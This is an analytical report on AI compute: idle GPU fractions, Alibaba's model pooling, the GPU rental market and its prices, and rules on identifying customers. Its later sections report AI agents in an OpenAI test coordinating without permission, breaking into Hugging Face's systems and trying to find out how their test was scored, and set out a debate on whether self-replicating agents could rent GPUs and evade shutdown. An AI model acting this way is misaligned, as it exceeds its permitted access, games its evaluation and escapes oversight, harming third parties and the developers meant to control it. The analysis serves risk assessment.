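A company that wants to answer every request promptly needs enough chips to meet its peak demand, *P*. If average demand is *A*, the average idle fraction of the fleet is 1 − *A*/*P*. For DeepSeek this is 1 − 226.75/278, or 18 per cent.

The result depends on the time interval used to measure demand. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, analysed a day of requests to a Microsoft service minute by minute, and three five-minute windows second by second. The table applies the formula to the paper's figures.

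| Demand | Peak divided by average | Idle fraction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's nodes over a day | 1.23 | 18% |
| Microsoft requests over a day, by minute | 1.7 | 41% |
| Microsoft, calmest five-minute window, by second | 1.58 | 37% |
| Microsoft, middle window, by second | 1.73 | 42% |
| Microsoft, most uneven window, by second | 4.22 | 76% |

DeepSeek's figure is lower partly because it is based on nodes in use, and a node still counts as fully in use when it has few requests for a few seconds. The Microsoft figures are based on requests. A company can let some requests wait briefly instead of buying chips for every spike, so its real idle fraction would be lower than the formula implies.

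A post on the forum of vLLM, a program for serving models, uses the same formula. *Structural GPU waste in DeepSeek-R1 inference anyone else measuring this* gives an idle fraction of 44 per cent for R1 in data from Alibaba, which implies a peak 1.8 times the average. An unsigned forum post is weak evidence. A company can reduce this waste by sharing chips among models or customers, which the post presents as the only way, or by moving work to quieter hours.

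The Alibaba data are the largest public record of such demand. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 3.54 billion requests to 12 models over four months. Demand peaked in the afternoon and fell sharply in the early morning, with especially large swings for a code-completion model. A few large customers caused most of the sudden bursts, probably because their software sent many requests at once. People chatting with a role-playing model caused hardly any. One general-purpose model had bursts throughout Monday and Tuesday but was calm by Thursday, so a company can't rely on a single daily pattern to decide how many chips it can lend out.

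*TokenScale* (2025) models a service that keeps up to four times the capacity its recent average demand requires, and concludes that the extra chips help but can't prevent every delay. Starting more chips during a burst is too slow, since loading a model and preparing it to run can take tens of seconds.

Companies also keep chips in reserve for failures. A large model usually runs on several chips, so one broken chip can stop the whole group. If DeepSeek had kept 10 per cent more nodes than its peak required, it would have had about 306, and its average idle fraction would have risen from 18 to 26 per cent. The reserve may look unused for months, but a company that lends it out has to be able to get it back within seconds.

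Rapid growth can fill idle capacity in weeks. Use of OpenAI's models by other companies' software grew from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March, or 16 to 18 per cent a month, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. If a company with DeepSeek's gap between average and peak demand grew at this rate, its average demand would pass its old peak in less than six weeks.

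### Alibaba's pooling of unpopular models

Alibaba Cloud's waste had a different source. It offers hundreds of models, and most have few users. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 94 per cent of 779 models received only 1.35 per cent of the requests but occupied 17.7 per cent of about 30,000 GPUs. These 5,300 or so GPUs each handled fewer than 0.2 requests a second, whereas a GPU with one popular model can handle several.

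One way to use idle GPUs is to put several models on each, but the models' parameters took up 25 gigabytes on average, so only two or three would fit. Another is to load a model when a request arrives and remove it after the answer, but this saves little because answers take so long to write. If requests for a model arrive at random at a rate λ and each takes *T* seconds, the chance that the model is busy at any moment is 1 − e^(−λT). Alibaba's unpopular models each received a request about every 27 seconds on average, and an answer took about 17 seconds, so nearly half of the models were in use at any moment, and a GPU could still serve only about two of them.

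The researchers' system, Aegaeon, can switch models in the middle of an answer. It interrupts one model, moves the record of its text to the server's ordinary memory, and runs another model for part of its answer. Users barely notice, because a model can generate text faster than they read it and the system sends the words at an even pace. The researchers cut the time lost in each switch by 97 per cent, to less than a second, mainly by keeping parts of the serving software running and loading the next model in advance. In tests, ten GPUs generated answers for 70 models while another six processed the input.

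Alibaba tried Aegaeon with 47 models that had previously occupied 1,192 H20s, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. With Aegaeon, the models needed 213 H20s, which is 82 per cent fewer. Average GPU utilization rose from between 13 and 34 per cent to 48 per cent over 70 hours, and the researchers saw no interruptions or responses that exceeded the time limits. More than half of the capacity still went unused, partly because Alibaba kept extra GPUs for peaks in demand and faults.

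Sharing GPUs among models can explain only part of the saving. Of the 47 models, 28 ran on one GPU each and 19 needed four, so 104 GPUs would have been enough to load every model once. The original 1,192 must have held many duplicate copies, perhaps in different regions or in reserve for bursts of requests, and Aegaeon probably made most of those copies unnecessary.

The 82 per cent saving also applies only to models with little traffic. If Alibaba saved as much on all 5,300 GPUs that served unpopular models, it would free about 4,400, or 15 per cent of the fleet. Alibaba Cloud (2025) later announced that it had deployed the main techniques on its platform. Other companies have the same problem. Yu, Qiao and colleagues, who include researchers from ByteDance and Alibaba Cloud, built *Prism*, a system that moves GPU memory between models as demand changes. OpenAI or Anthropic would gain less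 from such systems, because most of their traffic goes to a few popular models.

### Filling the quiet hours

A company can fill its quiet hours by offering discounts to customers with flexible deadlines. Since 2024, OpenAI has charged half price for requests if the customer can wait up to 24 hours for the answers, and DeepSeek's night-time discounts encouraged customers to move their work to those hours. To keep 278 nodes busy all day, DeepSeek would have needed enough flexible work to occupy 51 nodes on average, which would have made up 18 per cent of the fleet's work.

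Research can use the same hours, and some of it can even use gaps of a few seconds. When Gao and colleagues tested reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at tasks took more than 70 per cent of the training time. An attempt can pause for a few seconds without harm, so their system, ROSE, keeps two models on each serving GPU, one for customers and one that attempts training tasks. Customers' requests always take priority, and when a burst of them arrives, ROSE holds back new attempts and takes memory from the training model.

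The model being trained changes after every round, so ROSE also has to update the copies on the serving GPUs, which may be in another data centre. Sending the whole model took up to 145 seconds, even over a fast connection. But more than 95 per cent of the parameters don't change in a typical round, so ROSE sends only the ones that do, which took less than 20 seconds over a much slower link.

With 16 to 48 training GPUs and 16 to 64 serving GPUs, ROSE trained 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as systems with a fixed set of GPUs. Part of this gain came from the additional GPUs that the method is meant to provide. At least 99 per cent of customers' requests still met the response-time limits. The tests used models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which leave much more memory free than the largest commercial models.

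To measure how much capacity a typical service leaves unused, the researchers also replayed a day of real requests on eight H800s running an 8-billion-parameter model. Average utilization was 18.9 per cent for compute and 14.3 per cent for memory. These figures depend on the choice of eight GPUs for that amount of traffic, so they are weak evidence of how busy a large developer's chips are. The experiment does show that a different model could use the spare capacity without slowing customers' requests, provided the software gave those requests priority.

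### Idle GPUs at ordinary companies

The lowest published figures for GPU utilization come from companies that use AI but don't develop leading models. Cast AI examined tens of thousands of clusters on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and found an average of 5 per cent, according to TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'*. The clusters all used Kubernetes, a program that distributes work among servers. One organisation reached 49 per cent on its H200s and 30 per cent on its H100s. The H200 figure is close to what Alibaba achieved with Aegaeon, so about 50 per cent may be a realistic goal for a well-run service.

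Cast AI sells software that reduces waste in such clusters, so it benefits when customers believe they waste a lot. TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* puts the sample at roughly 23,000 clusters. It is an opinion piece by an employee of io.net, which connects owners of unused GPUs with people who want to rent them. The sample also doesn't represent the fleets of the large AI laboratories.

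Cast AI's 5 per cent matches the bottom of Epoch AI's range for inference, but the two figures almost certainly measure different things. Epoch's is the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic that it actually performs, and a chip at 5 per cent by that measure can have no room for more work. Cast AI's figure probably reflects mostly how long the GPUs were busy. A GPU that is busy for 5 per cent of the day works for 72 minutes, and someone else could use it for the other 23 hours or so.

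Companies keep such GPUs because they fear they won't get them back. New chips take months to arrive, so giving up a GPU is risky even for a team that needs it for only an hour a day. Replacements also became more expensive in January 2026, when AWS raised its price for reserved blocks of H200s by 15 per cent. This hoarding makes the shortage worse for everyone else.

Cast AI calculates that companies pay for 20 times as much GPU capacity as they use. They could not give up 95 per cent of it, because many of them need their GPUs during the same working hours. Nobody has published how much of the world's fleet is in clusters like theirs. The idle GPUs are also spread among thousands of customers, so the cloud companies that own them can't reassign them while the contracts last.

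### Developers with chips to spare

By late 2026, some AI developers had also rented more GPUs than they needed. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said that AI startups were quietly looking for other companies to take over their surplus GPUs. McKay (2026), in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*, describes one of them as a well-known startup with revenue of tens of millions of dollars a month. Another broker expected developers to rent out their servers between training runs.

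It is unclear how large this surplus was. The Information also reported that prices for multi-year rental contracts had fallen considerably and that some companies were rushing to sell GPUs. But McKay cites a same-day TechCrunch report that several rental price indexes were holding steady. Those indexes mostly cover neoclouds, so they might not reflect a change at the hyperscalers. There were also signs that AI spending had stalled because prices per token were falling and customers weren't buying enough extra tokens to make up for it.

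Some companies were still short of chips. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes startups that had rented all their GPUs and began buying some because they could not find enough to serve their customers. One company can easily have too many chips while another has too few when contracts last for years and each company has to guess its needs in advance.

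A surplus can also disappear quickly. In July 2026, Meta was planning to sell spare capacity to its competitors. Semafor took this as a sign that too few people were using Meta's models (*Meta cashes in on its excesses*, 2026). By October, Meta needed more capacity for its new product, Muse.

### How much a large developer could take from its own customers

OpenAI used about 870,000 H100e to serve its users at the end of 2025. If their demand followed the same daily pattern as DeepSeek's, an average of 160,000 H100e would have been idle, or 1 per cent of the 16 million operating worldwide. If it followed the pattern in the Microsoft data, about 360,000 would have been idle, or 2 per cent. The 160,000 H100e could have run about 2.3 million AI workers, or closer to 300,000 if their inputs were as long as those in agents' work.

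These are averages over a day, and OpenAI couldn't have used the chips for other work at its busiest hour. If its demand stayed at the peak for 16 hours and then fell as far as in the DeepSeek example, it would have had about 480,000 H100e idle, or 3 per cent of the world's fleet, for eight hours and none for the rest of the day. OpenAI also has users in more time zones than DeepSeek probably had, so its demand should fall less at night. Customers would not notice if OpenAI used these chips for other work, as long as it returned them before demand rose in the morning.

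OpenAI's researchers and half-price customers probably use its serving chips in the quiet hours, so they would notice if another system took that capacity. No large American developer has published how it uses its quiet hours, but in 2026 all of them had more work than their chips could handle. Anthropic began to limit its customers' use at peak hours. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that Noam Shazeer, a researcher Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back, lost computing capacity to another Google project soon before he left for OpenAI.

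Most of the capacity that customers leave free at a large laboratory is therefore probably already in use. The rest is likely to be the reserve for failures and the gaps of a few seconds between bursts of requests. A developer could run extra copies of its own model in those gaps, but would have to stop them whenever customers returned.

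## How much GPU capacity an unknown buyer could rent

A developer can run extra copies of a model on its own idle chips, but anyone else has to rent. Suppose a buyer has plenty of money but no reputation, credit history or relationship with a cloud company. It might be a new startup, or a group of AI agents that earns money and pays for its own servers. This buyer could not sign contracts as large as Anthropic's in 2026, so it would depend on the parts of the market open to unknown buyers.

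### Where a newcomer can rent

According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most of the GPU rental market consists of contracts for six months or longer at privately negotiated prices. AI laboratories dominate the four- and five-year contracts and often rent 50 megawatts or more at a time, enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. Smaller AI companies mostly sign for one to three years. Rentals of less than three months often come from the provider's leftover capacity.

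The simplest of these short rentals is on-demand service. The customer starts a server, pays by the hour or second, and can stop it at any time. Hyperscalers set a quota on how many servers of each kind an account can run, and a new customer who wants many GPUs usually has to request a higher quota. Even if a customer has a high quota, the cloud may have no GPUs free.

Many buyers had trouble renting cloud capacity in late 2026. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October that AWS had sold all its capacity for 2026, most for 2027 and a good part for 2028, according to CNA's *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says*. He said AWS always keeps some capacity for on-demand customers, but gave no figure. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that engineers had trouble getting even ordinary on-demand servers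 from AWS, and that other providers had similar shortages.

AWS also rents GPUs in reserved blocks for a fixed period, usually days or weeks. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, a block can start within 30 minutes or up to eight weeks later, and the customer can't cancel it. One block can contain up to 64 servers, and an organisation can hold at most 256 servers on any date across all its accounts. With eight GPUs in each server, the limits are 512 GPUs for a block and 2,048 for an organisation. If all of them were H100s, 2,048 GPUs would be 0.013 per cent of the 16 million H100e that may have been operating at the end of 2025.

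Customers pay AWS for a block of GPU time in advance, which suits a buyer with cash but no credit history. But the buyer may lose the GPUs when the block ends, because it has to reserve more time to keep them and AWS may have none to sell.

Neoclouds rent GPUs both on demand and on longer contracts. Nebius charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 on demand from October 2026 and gave discounts to customers who reserved large clusters for several months. Most large neoclouds prefer contracts of at least a year, and some of the largest have stopped renting out single servers, according to SemiAnalysis. The GPU shortage lets them choose their customers and ask for more money upfront.

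For the newest chips, a deposit can be a serious obstacle. Aran Khanna, the chief executive of Archera, said that access to a B300 required a two-year commitment with 25 to 30 per cent paid at the start (Stevens, 2026, *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*). Archera insures customers against commitments they end up not needing, so Khanna has a reason to stress the burden. At Nebius's on-demand price of $9.50 per GPU per hour, a server with eight B300s would cost $1.3 million over two years and require a deposit of $330,000 to $400,000, though a long contract would probably have a lower hourly price.

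Marketplaces list machines that belong to many owners. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025, updated October 2026) covered more than 15 providers and found the lowest H100 price, $1.49 an hour, on Vast.ai. Akash is a decentralized marketplace that records agreements between owners and renters on a blockchain. It advertised H100s at $2.73 an hour, according to *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), an article on Akash's own site.

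### Listed GPUs and usable GPUs

Public price lists are a poor guide to how many GPUs a buyer could get. On 3 December 2026 the price tracker *Cloud GPU Rental* showed 82 offers from several clouds and marketplaces, and classed 32 of them as H100s, H200s or other GPUs with about 80 gigabytes of memory. An offer may be for a single machine or for thousands that a cloud company rents out at the same price.

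An advertised GPU may also be unavailable. According to SemiAnalysis, providers usually keep their on-demand prices fixed for long periods and change them only when too many GPUs are idle or all of them are busy, so an advertised price doesn't reliably indicate whether any GPUs are free. In early 2026 on-demand GPUs of every type were sold out, and customers kept the ones they had even when prices rose.

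The best available test of supply is a search by SemiAnalysis for 64 H100 or H200 GPUs (eight servers). Half of the providers it asked were completely sold out, and most said that no GPUs of this generation were coming free from expiring contracts. SemiAnalysis often arranges rentals for AI laboratories, so an unknown buyer would probably not have done better. Supply was especially tight at the time of the search, but Jassy's remarks suggest that it was little better in October.

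GPUs need to be close together only for some uses. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, such as Kimi K2.6, takes up 500 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, so it fits on one server with 140 gigabytes left for the records of the text that each copy is working on. A buyer could run copies on servers in different countries, because each server works independently and the copies need to exchange only messages. Single GPUs in different places are much less useful because none of them could hold the model.

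A larger model has to be spread over several servers. Each server holds some of the model's layers, runs them for each token, and sends the intermediate result to the next server. In a 2024 forum discussion, one participant estimated whether an ordinary data-centre connection of 1 gigabyte a second would be fast enough for a model of 10 trillion parameters at one byte each, which would fit on 20 servers with eight H100s each.

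Servers passed each other 32,768 numbers per token, or about 32 kilobytes, so the connection could carry at most 30,000 tokens a second. The participant halved this to 15,000 to allow for inefficiency. If the model used a quarter of its parameters for each token, each server would do 2 × 10 trillion ÷ (4 × 20), or 250 billion, operations per token. At 15,000 tokens a second, that is 3.75 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, a little under a quarter of what eight H100s can do at full speed.

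That is within the range for ordinary inference, and the participant judged the connection borderline but probably good enough. At best, these 160 GPUs could run about 430 copies, each writing 35 tokens a second. The calculation leaves out time spent reading from memory, which would lower the number of copies for long inputs. The connection is also a bigger problem for models that use fewer of their parameters at a time. If the same model used only a sixteenth as many, the servers would still be limited to 15,000 tokens a second and would do only about 6 per cent of the arithmetic they could.

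Training needs much faster links than this. AWS places the servers in a reserved block near one another on a fast network, so 64 of them can do work that 64 marketplace servers from different owners cannot. AWS's higher price pays partly for this setup.

### What a budget buys

At $2.50 an hour for one H100, $1 million a month rents about 550 GPUs. This is 0.003 per cent of the 16 million H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's central case for the fleet operating at the end of 2025. Renting 1 per cent of that fleet, or 160,000 H100s, would cost about $3.5 billion a year.

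By October 2026, H100s cost more than $2.50 an hour to rent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of completed rentals from neoclouds, which gives more weight to larger ones, and a separate survey of advertised prices at 34 providers. The table compares these prices with those of Nebius and AWS's reserved blocks, using an average month of 730 hours.

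| Price basis | Price per H100-hour | GPUs for $1 million a month | Yearly cost of 160,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | $2.50 | 548 | $3.5 billion |
| Completed neocloud rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | 500 | $3.8 billion |
| Median advertised on-demand price, October 2026 | $3.53 | 388 | $4.9 billion |
| Nebius on demand, from October 2026 | $4.50 | 304 | $6.3 billion |
| AWS reserved blocks, October 2026 | $5.97 | 229 | $8.4 billion |

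A newcomer would probably pay more than $2.74. The index of completed rentals includes prices paid by customers who negotiated with neoclouds they already knew, while the Nebius and AWS prices are for services a newcomer could use. A newcomer could pay less on marketplaces for a small order, but the cheapest offers soon run out.

The world's fleet had also roughly doubled since the end of 2025. As it grows, a buyer with a fixed budget can rent a smaller share of it each month, even if prices stay the same. If the 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026 were all running by October, 1 per cent of the fleet would be 310,000 H100e. Renting that many H100s would cost $7.4 billion a year at $2.74 an hour, or $12.2 billion at $4.50. A budget of $1 million a month would rent less than 0.002 per cent of the fleet.

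Newer chips can cost slightly less for the same capacity. In July 2026 AWS charged $10.58 an hour for each GB200 GPU and $5.19 for an H100 in the United States, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. A GB200 counts as 2.5 H100e, so it cost nearly a fifth less per H100e. But AWS rented out GB200s only in groups of at least 36, and only at a site in Dallas. A full rack of 72 cost $556,000 a month.

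A small share of the world's chips can do a lot of work. If 500 H100s each produced tokens at the per-chip rate Epoch estimates for OpenAI's fleet in 2025, they could together do the work of about 7,000 people on tasks the model can complete. With the long inputs typical of agents' work, the number would be closer to 1,000. An unknown buyer would have to use an open-weight model, and both figures assume one that needs about as much computing as GPT-5.

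### Price rises in 2026

AWS raised the price of its reserved blocks three times in 2026. In January a 15 per cent rise took a server with eight H200s (H100s with more memory) from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. On 1 July AWS raised the price of several types of block by another 20 per cent, which it attributed to supply and demand, according to TradingPedia's *AWS Raises GPU Capacity Block Prices 20% for AI Workloads* (2026). In October it announced a third rise of around 15 per cent, which covered GPUs from the six-year-old A100 to the B300.

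The three rises together made H200s 59 per cent more expensive to reserve than at the start of the year. The price of an H100 rose 52 per cent, from $3.93 in an AWS example for March 2025 to $5.97 in October 2026.

Shortage was probably not the only cause. The German article *Amazon-Aktie* notes that Amazon had increased its investment plans because memory chips cost more, and may have been passing these costs on to its customers. But an owner can't easily charge more for old chips to cover such costs when the market has plenty of spare capacity. AWS had bought its A100 chips years earlier, so their higher price suggests that customers were renting whatever they could get.

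Neoclouds raised their prices too. Nebius announced increases of 17 to 21 per cent for on-demand GPUs from October, its second rise in three months, according to CNA's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. Its price for an H100 rose from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour, and for a B300 from $7.85 to $9.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. SemiAnalysis found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

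Data published in October by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showed that rental prices had risen since January by 160 per cent for the H200, 120 per cent for the B200 and 35 per cent for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The H200 and the H100 do arithmetic at the same speed, so the H200's larger increase may reflect demand for its larger memory, which lets it run larger models and more copies of a model.

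### How a large order would raise the price

The budgets in the table are calculated as if a buyer could rent any number of GPUs at the same price, which is realistic only for small orders. At $2.74 an hour, $1 million a month pays for 500 GPUs, about eight times as many as SemiAnalysis struggled to find. A buyer would rent the cheapest available GPUs first, then turn to more expensive providers. Once no GPUs were available, the buyer would have to offer a provider enough to turn away an existing customer whose contract was ending.

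Those customers have good reasons to stay. SemiAnalysis argues that users get five to ten times as much value from AI tools as they pay for them, so GPU prices could rise much further before many users stopped using the tools. This estimate is a rough guess, and SemiAnalysis uses the tools heavily itself and sells data to investors in the industry. But it also reports that AI laboratories were renewing contracts for their old H100s, in some cases until 2028, at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, which suggests they were reluctant to give up the chips.

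Chipmakers probably sold about 8 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, if sales kept growing at their earlier rate. An order for 160,000 H100e would be 2 per cent of that. But other companies had already reserved most of those chips, so the buyer would have to wait or pay one of them to give up its place.

The few large rentals that began within months show that getting capacity quickly can be expensive. Google appears to be paying SpaceX about $4.50 an hour per H100e, more than three times the typical long-term price in 2025. If an order for 160,000 H100s pushed the price from $2.74 to $4.50, the buyer would pay $2.5 billion a year more than the table suggests. A two-year contract at $2.74 would also require a deposit of around $2 billion under the terms Khanna described for B300s.

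Such an order could not be anonymous. Neoclouds often borrow to build data centres, and their lenders rely on the customer's contract for repayment. According to SemiAnalysis, a hyperscaler sometimes signs the contract and then rents the capacity to an AI laboratory, because lenders offer better terms when they trust the customer. An unknown company's promise to pay $4 billion a year would be worth little to a lender unless the company paid most of it in advance.

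### Rules on identifying customers

Providers have less reason to ask who the customer is when an order is small. A customer who pays in advance, or by the hour with a valid card, poses little financial risk. Little public evidence exists on how thoroughly each provider checks identity. In the 2024 forum discussion, one participant reported renting 24 H100s (three servers of eight) in the previous week without any identity check. This is only one anecdote, and GPUs were easier to rent then.

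In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identification requirement came from a January 2021 order that the revocation did not affect. Commerce had not issued a final rule by mid-2025.

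American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but they have generally not stopped Chinese companies from renting the same chips in other countries over the internet. A separate proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department the power to control such rentals. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it also needed the Senate's approval to become law.

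Both proposals are mainly about foreign customers, so they would affect an unknown American company much less. A rule for American cloud companies also would not automatically apply to a European neocloud. China has a broader identification law, in force since 2017, which was not written with AI chips in mind. It requires companies that provide services such as internet access and messaging to record users' real identities.

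An identification rule would probably have the most effect on orders of tens to thousands of GPUs. Larger orders already involve negotiations, deposits and lenders, while very small orders may not be worth the cost of checking. The benefit would also depend on whether providers shared what they learned, because a provider can't see what a customer rents elsewhere, even if it knows the customer's name.

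### The dispute over agents that rent chips

Participants in the 2024 forum discussion disagreed about whether the world could stop autonomously replicating AI systems from getting GPUs, and how dangerous these systems would be if it couldn't. Such a system obtains money and computers, copies itself onto the computers and keeps running without human help.

One participant thought that AI agents with roughly human abilities would be hard to shut down completely, even if governments made a serious effort. Their reasons were that owners around the world had untracked GPUs, many would sell or rent to almost anyone, and strict rules in the United States and allied countries would not cover every supplier. But the participant said they were not claiming that such agents could get 5 per cent or more of all GPUs, or as many as a well-funded company. The world could keep most GPUs from the agents,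 whose position would worsen as owners handled newer and better chips more carefully.

The main critic thought that agents might get money through crime, which is hard to prevent, but that it would be relatively easy to stop them from spending it on GPUs. The more agents there were, the easier they would be to notice and shut down. They would also have far less computing power than the AI laboratories, so they could keep up only if they were extremely good at improving themselves or the laboratories slowed down a lot. The critic added that governments able to agree on such a slowdown could also agree to restrict the agents' access to chips.

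A third view was that the agents would still make a slowdown harder, because cutting off every agent might be considerably more difficult than slowing down a few companies. One participant guessed that capable AI systems outside human control would make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20 per cent less likely to work.

Market data strongly support the disclaimer about 5 per cent. Five per cent of the fleet at the end of 2025 was 800,000 H100e, an amount between what SpaceXAI and Meta's laboratory used. Renting that much would have cost $19 billion a year at $2.74 per H100e per hour, more than OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, and the price would have risen long before any buyer rented that much. By October 2026, 5 per cent was about 1.5 million H100e. No combination of on-demand servers, reserved blocks and marketplace offers comes close to that amount. AWS, for example,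 limits one organisation to 2,048 GPUs.

The data also support the critic's point that a group of agents would fall behind the laboratories. With $1 million a month, the group could rent 500 H100s, and OpenAI had about 3,500 times that capacity at the end of 2025. To keep that ratio from growing, the agents' budget would have to grow as fast as OpenAI's fleet, which was quadrupling every year.

The claim that payments for GPUs are easy to stop has less support. The survey of advertised prices covered 34 providers, and a restriction would have to reach nearly all of them to exclude someone who wanted only a few servers. In 2026 the GPU shortage did more than any rule to keep newcomers out, because the providers had nothing to rent out. The shortage would no longer keep them out if demand for AI fell, and some startups were already trying to transfer servers they didn't need to other users.

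Money might not limit the agents for long, either. Renting 500 H100s costs about $33,000 a day. If agents running on them did the work of 1,000 people, each person's daily work would cost $33, compared with the $400 to $800 a software engineer earns in a day. Agents that found customers for even a small part of this work could pay their rent and expand. But dealing with many customers as well as many providers would make them easier to detect, as the critic argued.

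The two sides nearly agreed about the most serious danger. The participant who thought replicating agents would be hard to shut down accepted that the agents would need much greater abilities or resources to do major harm. Another pointed out that an AI system inside a laboratory could be a threat even if it could never survive on rented servers, because its developer might give it broad access to the company's computers with few controls.

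## The agents that coordinated in a July 2026 test

AI agents inside a laboratory run on chips that their developer has already supplied, so they don't have to rent any. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems while running on capacity that OpenAI had assigned to them. This is the best-documented case of many copies working together without permission. Calculating the system's share of the world's chips requires deciding which copies count as one system, because that choice changes the share by a factor of more than a hundred.

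### Scale and outcome

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to take a test of hacking ability, intending each to work alone. But between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI examining its records.

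The agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face called in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents had attacked the company mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored. By 13 July they had not found a general way to cheat on it.

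The figure of 1,200 is fairly reliable. A text search of OpenAI's records for agents that had used the main message board found 1,196 transcripts. The figure of 700 is less certain, because the investigators relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts and judge which agents had joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that the attacking agents ran on. The investigators caught it making several errors and expected there were others. OpenAI's report gave no number of agents, but the company said METR's figure was accurate, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

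### How many chips the agents needed

OpenAI has not published how much computing the group used. OpenAI (2026) said only that its models spent "a substantial amount of inference compute" on getting access to the internet. The company gave the agents budgets of different sizes, but removed some quantitative details from the investigators' report to protect its intellectual property.

As a rough estimate, if each of the 1,200 agents wrote 50 tokens a second without stopping, the group would have written 60,000 tokens a second. At 460 tokens a second per H100e, the average rate estimated for OpenAI's fleet in 2025, this would take about 130 H100e, or about 16 servers with eight H100s each. That is less than 0.01 per cent of the 1.74 million H100e OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

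The assumed speed is reasonable. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces 4.3 million a day. Many of the agents ran for several days, and their transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. But the estimate overstates how many agents ran at the same time by counting all 1,200. Some started only on 10 or 11 July, and a large fraction stopped early on 12 July.

The number of tokens each chip can produce is much less certain. An agent that has worked for days has a long record to process, which could cut the rate from 460 tokens a second to about 60. Each agent would then need nearly eight times as much computing capacity, and a larger model would need still more. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the model behind most of the agents, but its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

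Bills for other groups of agents provide a check. Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, ran 100 copies of its programming agent for 30 days. They used 603 billion tokens, which cost $1.3 million, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*. Requests averaged about 79,000 tokens, so most of the total was probably text that the agents reread at every step. The bill comes to $18 an hour per agent, or about $4 without the faster mode Steinberger had chosen.

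These are the prices that customers pay. If 70 per cent of the price is OpenAI's margin, as The Information reported in December 2025, the computing cost $5.40 an hour per agent in the fast mode and $1.25 in the normal mode. At $1.30 an hour for each H100e, an agent would use about four H100e in the fast mode and one in the normal mode. The basic estimate allows each agent a ninth of an H100e, so Steinberger's agents would have used roughly 40 times as much computing as the estimate allows in the fast mode and 9 times as much in the normal mode.

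Anthropic's research agents may have cost even more. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, nine agents worked on an AI safety problem for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is $22.50 per agent-hour, enough to pay for 9 H100e at $2.50 an hour each, or 17 at $1.30. That much computing is 80 to 160 times the basic estimate, but part of the cost probably came from experiments the agents ran.

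Ten times the basic estimate is therefore probably the most accurate figure for agents that mainly read, write and use software tools. A hundred times is possible for agents that run at high speed or train their own models.

Anthropic's internal agents are a useful comparison because there are many more of them. The company has said roughly 30,000 ran at once on its main internal platform. The table shows the capacity each group would need at each level of computing per agent, as a share of its developer's fleet at the end of 2025 and of the 16 million H100e then operating worldwide.

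| Agents | Cost per agent | Capacity (H100e) | Share of developer's fleet | Share of the world's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 at OpenAI | Basic estimate | 130 | 0.007% | 0.0008% |
| 1,200 at OpenAI | 10 times | 1,300 | 0.07% | 0.008% |
| 1,200 at OpenAI | 100 times | 13,000 | 0.7% | 0.08% |
| 30,000 at Anthropic | Basic estimate | 3,300 | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| 30,000 at Anthropic | 10 times | 33,000 | 2.7% | 0.2% |
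| 30,000 at Anthropic | 100 times | 330,000 | 27% | 2% |

Both developers had more chips by the middle of 2026, so the real shares were smaller. Anthropic was using about 2.5 million H100e in the third quarter, which would reduce the 27 per cent to 13 per cent.

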